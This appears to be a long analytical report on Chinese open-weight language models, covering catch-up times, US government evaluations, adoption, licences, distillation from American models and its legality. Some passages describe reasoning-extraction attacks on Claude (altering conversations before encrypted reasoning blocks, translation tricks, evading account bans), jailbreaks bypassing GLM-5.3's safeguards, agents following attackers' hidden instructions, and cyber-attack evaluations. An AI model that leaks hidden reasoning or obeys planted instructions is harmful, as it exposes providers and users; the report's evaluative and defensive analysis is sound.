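*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) measured how long open models take to catch up with a fixed target. It divided the history of language models into three eras and used different tests for each: simple questions and short programs for the first, hard reasoning for the second, and long agentic tasks for the third. It set the best score in each era to 100 and averaged the tests.

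| Era | First closed model | Open model that caught up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months from its API release |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on which model marks the start of an era. If the agentic era starts with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5, GLM-5.2 took six months to catch up. The leading closed models also keep improving while open models catch up to an earlier one, so a shorter catch-up time does not mean that the current gap is closing.

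Two reasonable methods give different dates for when DeepSeek's R1 caught up. Counting back Raschka's figure of 130 days from R1's release gives 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview, so on that index the original R1 had already caught up. In the August study, the original R1 was still 12.1 points short, and only its May 2025 update closed the gap.

K3 scored higher than Fable 5 in the August study, but Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better tools, such as Claude Code. They also think public tests are easy to train for, because a company can build practice tasks that closely resemble them.

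### The US government's tests

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. NIST lists evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, but none devoted to the other three companies.

To combine its tests, CAISI uses a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

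$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

The table combines the evaluation of V4-Pro with CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

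| Test | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 75% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 42% | 60% | 78% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 39% | 46% | 71% |

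In the first three rows, which use well-known public tests, the Chinese models are close to the American ones. They fall far behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and has never published, so no company could have trained for it. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its report, V4-Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. But CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

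CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, compared R1, its May 2025 update and V3.1 with four American models on 19 tests. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In a simulated office, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. CAISI also found that one American model did similar work to DeepSeek's for 35% less on average, but by the spring of 2026 DeepSeek's V4-Pro was cheaper than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests.

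CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It fixed 56.2% of the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 54.8% for V3.1, 66.7% for Claude Opus 4 and 42.6% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. On one mathematics test it scored 93.1%, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5. When CAISI tested it on political questions, it agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

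CAISI and the British institute tested K3 jointly in July 2026, but only on hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome into working attacks. It earned 32% of the available points, and GLM-5.2 earned 24%. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

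GLM-5.3 soon overtook K3 in cyber capability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), quotes CAISI's September finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It also reports that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic is a competitor, but Epoch AI independently reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on versions that lacked them, for roughly $1,000 each.

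CAISI has an institutional interest in finding that American models are ahead. When it published its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates", and his department also runs the export controls on chips. Outsiders also cannot rerun PortBench to check CAISI's results. But CAISI chose its tests for V4-Pro before seeing the results, reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond and reported that V4-Pro was cheap. The British institute's similar results on hacking also make it unlikely that political pressure produced the gap.

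The technical objections are stronger. CAISI limits how many tokens a model may use on a task and runs agents with general-purpose software, so a model that needs more tokens or its maker's tools will score lower. Prompts can matter too. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without one that Z.AI recommends. In the tests of K3 and GLM-5.2, CAISI also turned off the American models' outer safeguards. That fairly measures what the models can do, but it overstates the hacking help an ordinary customer of Claude or GPT would get. By contrast, anyone who downloads K3 or GLM-5.3 can remove its safeguards.

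### Downloads and derived models

A download count records how often computers fetch a model's files. A company that installs the same model on a thousand servers may add a thousand downloads, while a customer who uses it through an API adds none.

Alibaba leads by a wide margin. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. But UC Today's *Mozilla Report* lists 942 million Hugging Face downloads for Qwen in February and 476 million for Meta's Llama. If 942 million was Qwen's all-time total, that total would have had to quadruple by August, so the two sources probably count downloads differently. Both put Qwen far ahead of the American models.

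Derived models are better evidence of serious use, because someone had to fine-tune, compress or otherwise change the original and upload the result. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 derived from Google's models, according to Constellation Research. Qwen had 4.7 times as many as Llama and was gaining about 200 a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, perhaps because it includes models on other sites. Many of the derived models may have few or no users.

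Neither measure is very informative about the newest and strongest models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and that no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. Few people have the hardware to run K3. A month after its release, even K2 Thinking, the strongest Chinese model when it came out, had only a tenth as many downloads as R1 had a month after its own.

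*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 important open models by downloads, derivatives and other measures. It found that Chinese models as a group overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. According to Hugging Face (2026), Chinese models made up 41% of its downloads over the year to early 2026.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's figures show which models developers choose to run, including models too large to download. DeepSeek overtook Google in number of requests on 3 August 2026, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Eight of that month's top ten models by tokens processed had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Mozilla.

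DeepSeek did not have the strongest model at the time, but V4-Pro's list price was $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $15 for K3. OpenRouter suits developers who compare prices and switch often. It does not count customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or companies that run a model on their own servers, so its rankings do not measure any company's share of the whole market.

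Mozilla's survey of professional developers found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often, which Mozilla attributes to the difficulty of deploying those models.

### Licences

The most capable models do not have the freest licences. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) compares the licence terms of most of the leading families, and the table adds StepFun.

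| Company | Model | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | MIT | Keep the copyright notice |
| Alibaba | Open Qwen models | Mostly Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices |
| StepFun | Step 3.7 Flash | Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices |
| Z.AI | GLM-5.3 | Its own | Security review for companies with revenue above $10 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Its own | Separate agreement for large sellers of model access; very large products must display the name |
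| MiniMax | M3 | Its own | Separate agreement above $20 million a year; limits on use |

Z.AI, Moonshot AI and MiniMax all used looser terms for earlier models. The new conditions mostly affect large companies, especially cloud providers that might sell the model more cheaply than its developer, and would hardly affect researchers or small businesses. Lambert points out that courts have not tested many of these terms, and that few companies have obeyed rules about displaying a model's name.

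Licenses for American open models vary in the same way. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0, while Meta's Muse Spark Open has a $20 million threshold like K3's. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

A generous licence is less useful if the company withholds its best model. Alibaba keeps the weights of its Max models private, and StepFun did the same with Step 5 Preview until October. Of the six, only DeepSeek offered the weights of its strongest model under a standard open licence in September.

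### Chinese developers outside the six

Chinese companies outside the six also release open models. Xiaomi releases its MiMo models under the MIT License, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* lists Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent among the companies that released open models after R1's success. ByteDance owns TikTok and runs Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat and develops the Hunyuan models.

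## How much of their ability came from copying

The NSA, CISA and the FBI call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy. Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, had written in Interconnects in February 2026 that he would not call it a crucial factor even in the companies' post-training, meaning all training after pretraining.

In principle, Moonshot AI could settle how much of Kimi K3's ability came from copying by training it twice in the same way, once with the American models' replies and once without, and comparing the results. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank that favours action against the companies, explains why outsiders can't run this experiment. They lack the starting model, the company's own data and the collected replies, and training at that scale costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The companies could run a smaller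 version and may well have done so, but they have published no results.

### What each answer predicts

If distillation is the main source of the six companies' ability, those that collected the most output from American models should tend to have the best models. Their models should be weak at tasks that nobody gave the American models. Losing access to the American models should set the companies back by many months.

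If copying is one aid among several, pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and computing power should explain most of the differences between the companies. A company that loses access to the American models should also keep improving, though more slowly or at greater cost.

Some of the evidence is consistent with copying having contributed either a lot or a little. CNAS notes that Chinese models come close to American ones on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified and do worse on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. This may be because coding skill is easier to copy, but a company with limited computing power would also choose to work on coding first, because customers pay for it. The release dates that rule out some of the models the companies allegedly copied, and R1-Zero's success without example answers, show that the companies can do a lot by themselves, but not how much copying added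 to the finished models.

### Requests per day

Anthropic's September totals cover periods of different lengths, so they are easier to compare as daily averages.

| Company | Exchanges counted, 2026 | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July, 92 days | 1,640,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July, 92 days | 250,000 |
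| Z.AI | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |

MiniMax's 13 million exchanges from the February disclosure have no start date, and nobody has published a count for StepFun.

The ranking by request rate does not match the ranking by model strength. In September, Moonshot AI and Z.AI had the strongest open-weight models of the six but the two lowest rates in the table. DeepSeek sent roughly four times as many requests a day as either of them, but its V4-Pro was weaker than their models.

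That is fairly weak evidence against the simplest version of the agencies' claim. DeepSeek's two weeks of traffic came after V4-Pro's release and could only have helped a successor. The counts also cover only Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a separate effort, begun in the first week of July, to extract hidden reasoning from its models, and the agencies say that Z.AI used GPT-5.5 as well as Claude.

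The exchanges also differ greatly in value. Z.AI averaged about 300,000 a day during its ten busiest days in June and fewer than 60,000 on the other seven, but most of the June requests only tidied up reasoning it had already captured. Anthropic describes one unnamed company that sent over 12,000 requests, about as many as Alibaba sent in ten minutes, and tried a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning in each one. Nearly all of them failed, but the company used the few that worked in a much larger campaign.

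### From exchanges to tokens

The next table shows how long each company would need, at its average rate, to collect as much text as Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set (20 billion tokens) and as much as V4-Pro's pretraining data (33 trillion). It assumes that each reply is 5,355 tokens long, the average for the training examples for DeepSeek's R1, which is a reasonable length for a reply that includes its reasoning.

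| Company | Tokens per day | Time to collect a fine-tuning set | Time to collect a pretraining set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 8.8 billion | 2 days | 10 years |
| DeepSeek | 4.6 billion | 4 days | 20 years |
| Moonshot AI | 1.3 billion | 15 days | 67 years |
| Z.AI | 1.1 billion | 19 days | 84 years |

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 810 billion tokens, which is 40 times Olmo 3's fine-tuning set and 2.5% of V4-Pro's pretraining data. Lambert considers it very reasonable to use a fine-tuning set ten times the size of Olmo 3's. Even with a set that large, Alibaba would have had four times as much text as it could use for fine-tuning, so it could have discarded most of it.

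The total depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. Lambert estimated 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot AI and MiniMax in February. At that length, Alibaba's exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 5 to 11% of V4-Pro's pretraining data.

Much of that text would be repeated, however. When a model works as an agent, the software sends the whole conversation back to it at every step. In a session of 50 steps that each add 500 tokens, the model handles 637,500 tokens, or 12,750 per exchange, but only 25,000 of them are new. At 500 new tokens per exchange, Alibaba would have collected about 76 billion tokens, nearly four times Olmo 3's fine-tuning set and 0.2% of V4-Pro's pretraining data. Under any of these assumptions, the replies could fill a fine-tuning set several times over but could not have replaced pretraining.

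CNAS overstates the volume when it says that the tokens Anthropic reported in February, even divided among three companies, exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". It uses Lambert's total and an Epoch AI estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for R1. On those figures, an equal share would be 8 to 21 times as large as the R1 set, or about one order of magnitude. The shares were also far from equal, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have come to less than 4 billion tokens, fewer than the R1 set. Lambert thought they would make a negligible difference to V4 and guessed that a small team had collected them without much of the company knowing.

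Lambert made that judgement when the known total was 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's September figures, including Xiaomi's, add up to about twelve times that, so his conclusion about volume no longer holds, but his argument about what a teacher model can supply does not depend on volume.

### What a teacher can supply

A teacher's text helps most during fine-tuning. The model already has the knowledge it needs but must learn how to use it, for example to plan a long programming job or recover from a failed test. A few thousand good examples can teach this. According to Lambert, the gain is largest when a company wants an ability it has not yet built its own training process for. Copying then saves the months needed to build one. The advantage fades as more models acquire the ability. Claude Opus 4.6 was an unusually good teacher of agentic work in early 2026, whereas many models could already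 teach mathematics.

A teacher can also make RL possible. In DeepSeek's method, the model attempts each problem 16 times and learns nothing if every attempt fails. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in a group of 16 attempts. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises its success rate to 10%, that chance becomes 81%, so the model learns from most of its groups of attempts instead of wasting most of them. CNAS calls this a flywheel, because a better fine-tuned model can learn from harder problems. The teacher contributes mainly at the start.

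A teacher model can help during RL by grading those attempts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that a company can also ask a grading model to explain its criteria, then train its own model on the explanation. Lambert thinks DeepSeek is extremely unlikely to have used Claude as a live grader during RL, because its requests were spread over so many accounts. Other companies have allegedly used Claude to build the practice tasks. Xiaomi, for example, had it reconstruct programmers' working environments from saved transcripts for a model to practise in.

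CNAS argues that copying also helps pretraining. Comparing token counts can be misleading here, because a teacher model may output only one word, "keep" or "discard", to determine whether a web page with thousands of tokens goes into the training data. Lambert says that most distillation is of this kind, where a model uses many tokens to clean up a much smaller amount of text. A company can do this with many different models, including its own, so losing access to one would matter less.

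Copying also reduces the need for chips, as both CNAS and Lambert point out. The saving is small if one counts only the computing needed to generate the tokens. Generating a token takes about a third as much computing as training on one, so a model the size of V4-Pro could generate 810 billion tokens with less than 1% of the computing used to pretrain it. But a weaker model would have to generate far more than that to get the same number of good answers. If one attempt in 50 was good enough to keep, the computing needed would rise to about 40% of the pretraining run. The real saving lies between these figures and is largest for the hardest tasks, on which the weaker model fails most often.

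Text generated by Claude cannot replace a data centre, fast training software or a good attention design, although Claude can help engineers write some of the software.

### How a student can pass its teacher

Suppose a teacher model solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time. A student model that imitates all its answers perfectly will also solve 60%, because the fine-tuning loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, mistakes included. The company can raise the student's score by testing each answer and training only on those that pass. Reinforcement learning then needs no teacher. The reward depends only on whether the student's own answer is right, so the score can keep rising past 60%.

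Lambert thinks a Chinese company is unlikely to pass the American leaders through distillation, but he considers it possible because Claude Sonnet once passed Opus. So Kimi K3's lead in front-end coding does not prove that Moonshot AI learned the skill without Claude.

### The argument from the companies' behaviour

CNAS makes the best case for the agencies' view. Companies in a fiercely competitive market put skilled people and money into collecting American models' replies for months or years. If the replies did not help, CNAS writes, the effort would be "a remarkable strategic error".

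The argument is convincing, but it shows only that copying was worth more than it cost. The replies were very cheap compared with the companies' research budgets, so copying would be worthwhile even if it brought a release forward by only two weeks. Sanctions were also a risk, but a remote one until 2026.

CNAS also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". CNAS adds that China has few firms like Scale AI, which sells expert-written training data to American developers, and suggests that Chinese companies get such data from American models. That is plausible for written examples but less convincing for practice tasks, because Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.AI all say they built enormous numbers of them in-house, although Z.AI allegedly had Claude's help.

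### Experiments that measure the gain

The clearest published figures come from *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026), although the study was designed to test whether a finished model shows traces of its teacher. To make distilled models for the test, the researchers fine-tuned four small models on about 1,000 answers at a time, each cut to at most 2,048 tokens. The table shows scores on MATH-500, a mathematics test, for one of the study's two sets of questions.

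| Student | Before | After Llama 3.3 70B | After Qwen3-8B | After gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.6% | 34.0% | 36.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.8% | 42.6% | 45.6% | 53.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 23.6% | 27.4% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 42.0% | 48.0% | Dropped | Dropped |

The best result, a 13.6-point rise, used at most two million tokens. Alibaba, at its average rate, would have collected that many in about 20 seconds. The two teachers that write out their reasoning, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b, helped more than Llama 3.3 in the three rows where all three can be compared.

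Training on a teacher's text did not always help. Rawat and colleagues trained 24 student models and kept only the 19 that improved on two mathematics tests. Four of the five they dropped were versions of the Llama student trained on the reasoning teachers' answers. This fits Lambert's warning that a good teacher can make a student worse.

The gains may not carry over to large models. A 3-billion-parameter model has much more to learn from gpt-oss-120b than Kimi K3 has from Claude. A related Qwen2.5 model had memorised much of MATH-500, so some of the Qwen students' gains may have come from fine-tuning that taught them to use what they had already memorised.

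Anthropic has tested a harder task. The Chinese journalist 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. This 8.6-point difference is large for this test, on which many leading models score between 70% and 80%. But it only measures how much full reasoning adds over summaries. Measuring the total gain from copying would also require the student's score before it learned from Claude, which 许 does not report.

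*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the same pattern. OpenAI trained student models in coding and defensive security, first through fine-tuning and then through a little RL. Models fine-tuned on exact reasoning still did better after the RL than those fine-tuned on summaries. A long period of RL might erase that advantage, since R1-Zero nearly matched the finished R1 in mathematics without any example answers.

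### Finding a teacher in a finished model

A test that could identify the teacher from the model alone would make secret evidence unnecessary. The obvious method is to measure how well the suspected student predicts each possible teacher's replies. Rawat and colleagues found this unreliable, because some teachers simply write more predictable text than others. They therefore compare the student $S$ with an earlier model $R$ from the same family:

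$$f = \ell_R(y) - \ell_S(y)$$

Here $\ell$ is a model's average loss per token on a teacher's reply $y$. Suppose the earlier model has a loss of 1.20 on Claude's replies and 1.10 on Gemini's, and the later model has losses of 0.90 and 1.05. The loss fell by 0.30 on Claude's replies and by 0.05 on Gemini's, so Claude is more likely to be the teacher.

The method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students. For one student and three different teachers, it worked after only 32 training examples. It also correctly picked R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of seven publicly released models.

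It is harder to tell whether any model on the list was the teacher, because the real teacher may be missing from it. The test then needs a threshold, which Rawat and colleagues set using models whose teachers they knew.

| Test on the 19 students | Distilled students detected | False accusations with the real teacher removed | Correct verdicts in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set with other students of the same teacher | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 63 of 76 |
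| Threshold set without that teacher | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 46 of 76 |

An outsider testing Kimi K3 for traces of Claude has no collection of models known to have learned from Claude, so the second row is closer to their situation. In that row, the test identified the wrong teacher in about a quarter of the cases where the right one was missing.

Hidden reasoning is an even bigger obstacle. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, they could not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven models. Anthropic and OpenAI hide the full reasoning of Claude and GPT, so an outside researcher would face much the same problem. The two companies would not, because they have the full reasoning. Anthropic has also trained student models on Claude's reasoning, so it could set the threshold properly.

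The study describes its findings about well-known models as preliminary. For DeepSeek's R1, the possible teachers ranked near the top were OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight Alibaba model. A second test looked for o1's habit of using unusual typographic characters. R1 showed this trait about 13 times as strongly as student models known to have learned from o1. A result that extreme may reflect the choice of comparison model, which was much older and smaller than R1, more than any learning from o1. The character test also gave a statistically significant result for three of nine models that should not have learned from o1, although they scored lower than the real students. One author works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research.

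The main method pointed to R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview as the most likely teachers of OpenAI's own open-weight gpt-oss models. The paper had no suitable earlier model for comparison and gives this result little weight. Still, anyone who treats the R1 result as proof against DeepSeek would have to treat this one as evidence against OpenAI.

The most believable of these results concerns two of the six companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Alibaba released a preview of QwQ-32B in November 2024 and the finished model in March 2025. DeepSeek released R1 between those dates, and the finished QwQ-32B shows a strong trace of it. R1's licence allows such copying. Some of what a Chinese company learned from other models may therefore have come from its Chinese competitors, although they could have learned some of that from an American model.

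Other methods are further from use on the six companies' models. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only the student's weights, but the work was on image models. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) proposes that the provider mark its replies. When several next words would do equally well, the teacher chooses the one that would leave the most detectable trace in a stand-in student. The mark survives even if the provider does not know the real student's design. This method cannot detect copying from replies that companies collected before the provider began to use it. A company might also weaken the trace by having another model rewrite the replies.

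None of these methods relies on asking a model for its name, which it may simply have picked up from web pages.

### The October safeguards

A better test began in the autumn of 2026, when it became much harder to extract reasoning from the American models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, says early evidence shows that new measures cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) says this figure refers to reasoning tokens.

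Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains the main change. Claude returns its reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer's software sends back with the next message. Distillers had made Claude print the block's contents by altering the conversation before it. Claude's API now rejects a request if anything before the block has changed, unless the customer agrees to have the block removed. This applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts opened since 31 August on several other models. On some models, a block also works only in the account that produced it, so a banned company can't reuse its saved blocks in new accounts.

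Anthropic also blocks requests that try to extract reasoning, for example by asking Claude to translate it into another language. Since 24 September it has charged for many of the requests it blocks. 许 reports that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. OpenAI tightened its defences at about the same time. In its own attack tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei's account of OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

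A cut of this size would hurt some companies much more than others. If it applied equally to each company's earlier traffic, Alibaba would need three weeks to eight months to collect 20 billion tokens of reasoning, and Moonshot AI five months to four years.

If the agencies are right that copying is the core of the Chinese models' ability, those fine-tuned after October should fall further behind American models, especially in long coding and agentic tasks. They should still match American models from before October, whose reasoning the companies may have stored, but have trouble matching newer ones. The gap should widen most for the companies that relied most on Claude's and GPT's reasoning.

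If copying is one of several things that help the Chinese companies, their models should stay roughly three to eight months behind American ones, the gap that most estimates gave for 2026. New Chinese models should improve mainly as the companies add computing power and practice tasks, though they might cost more to train or come out less often.

The first models released after the announcement don't show how much the companies relied on copying. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 days after the announcement, so it must have done most of the training beforehand. MiniMax M4 and StepFun's Step 5 came out in December, but they could still have used data from the summer. Models whose fine-tuning begins in 2027 will be better evidence.

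Their results will still need careful reading. Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects, so the 90 to 99% figure would not include a company that disguised its extraction better. Summaries of Claude's reasoning remain available, and Anthropic's own student model scored 71.8% after learning from them. A company could also switch to less protected American models or to open-weight ones. And the gap would change regardless of copying if the American companies sped up or China got more chips.

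Comparing the six companies with Chinese developers that nobody has accused, such as ByteDance and Tencent, can partly show how much copying helped. More chips or faster American progress should affect both groups in much the same way, while losing access to Claude's reasoning should hurt only the companies that used it. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese companies also learn from one another's open models.

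## Whether the copying was unlawful, and what has been done about it

American politicians usually call the copying theft. The main bill against it is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and in a November report the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House China committee say Beijing is using "stolen intelligence" to catch up. In the advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI make the milder accusation that the six companies breached the American providers' terms of use.

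Distillation itself is legal in the United States. In *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, Lee (2026) writes that the legal stakes depend on how the developer got access to the teacher model and on the contracts and statutes that limit that access. As of early December 2026, no American developer was known to have sued any of the six, so lawyers have had to rely on rulings about other kinds of copying.

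### Contract

Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* calls contract law "the real battleground". To win a contract claim, Anthropic or OpenAI would have to show that a company agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss. The breach would be easy to show if the company trained on the American models' replies, because the terms forbid using those replies to build competing models.

Anthropic would find it harder to show who agreed to its terms. A Chinese developer that bought Claude's replies from a reseller may never have accepted them. An employee who opened an account under a false name did accept them, but Anthropic would have to prove that the employee was acting for the company. Anthropic's loss is also hard to measure, since the account holders presumably paid for many of the replies and nobody knows how many customers Anthropic lost as a result of the copying.

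Copyright law may also block a contract claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's contract claim against Bright Data, which had collected posts from X in bulk. The judge reasoned that X was trying to create a private copyright in text it did not own. A Chinese defendant could make the same argument about Claude's replies.

Even a successful claimant might struggle to collect damages, because China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Alibaba and MiniMax are more exposed to enforcement than DeepSeek, because Alibaba's shares trade in New York and MiniMax earns most of its revenue outside mainland China.

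### Copyright in the replies

A copyright claimant must own protected text and show that the defendant copied it. American copyright law protects only human authorship. Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* reports that the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally do not make a user the author of a model's output. The Office also rejected the argument that the law had to change because foreign companies were distilling American models.

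Most of Claude's replies therefore have no copyright owner. If a user's creative contribution earned a copyright, it would belong to the user, and in this dispute the user is the company accused of copying. Chinese law would not help Anthropic much either. The Beijing Internet Court protected an AI-generated picture in 2023, but it gave the copyright to the person who prompted the model.

Monash Lens compares distillation to the reverse engineering that American courts allowed in *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, where companies took software apart to learn how it worked. The comparison depends on the distiller having had lawful access to the model, which Anthropic and the agencies dispute. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) also rules out patent claims, because training on a model's replies does not by itself copy a patented method.

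### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The claimant must also show that the defendant got it by improper means. Both Sokhansanj and the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *The Legal Controversy Around AI Knowledge Distillation* express doubt that a model's ordinary replies are trade secrets, since anyone with an account can obtain them.

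A court might view millions of replies differently from a single one. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, the defendants had collected life insurance quotes in bulk from a public website. A federal appeals court let the trade-secret claim proceed because they had allegedly taken enough of the database behind the site to threaten its owner's business. Sokhansanj thinks this reasoning does not extend to distillation, because a language model has no store of finished answers comparable to Compulife's secret database of quotes.

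A legal newsletter post, *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, takes the opposite view. It argues that only people who own a product outright have the right to reverse-engineer it, and that customers who accepted terms and broke them cannot rely on that right. It also counts fake accounts and disguised routes as improper means. That may be right, but improper means are not enough if the information was never secret.

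Because Anthropic encrypts Claude's hidden reasoning, a trade-secret claim over it would be much stronger than one over the visible reasoning that Alibaba allegedly collected. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full private reasoning, and that there was no evidence of this. In September Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of obtaining Claude's. A court would still have to decide whether Claude's reasoning about a customer's own question is Anthropic's secret.

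American trade-secret law can apply to a foreign company if part of the misconduct took place in the United States. In 2024 an appeals court applied the law to worldwide sales by Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had used files taken from Motorola.

### Computer-access law and fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. Breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled in favour of a police officer who had searched a police database in return for money, because he was entitled to use the database even though his motive was improper.

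Sokhansanj nevertheless considers this law a more promising route than trade secrets. A company that opens new accounts after a provider bans its old ones knows that the provider wants to keep it out. Anthropic says that after it banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba's traffic moved to a second. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered a state website with other people's credentials. The comparison is imperfect because those credentials belonged to real people, while Anthropic itself issued the allegedly fraudulent accounts.

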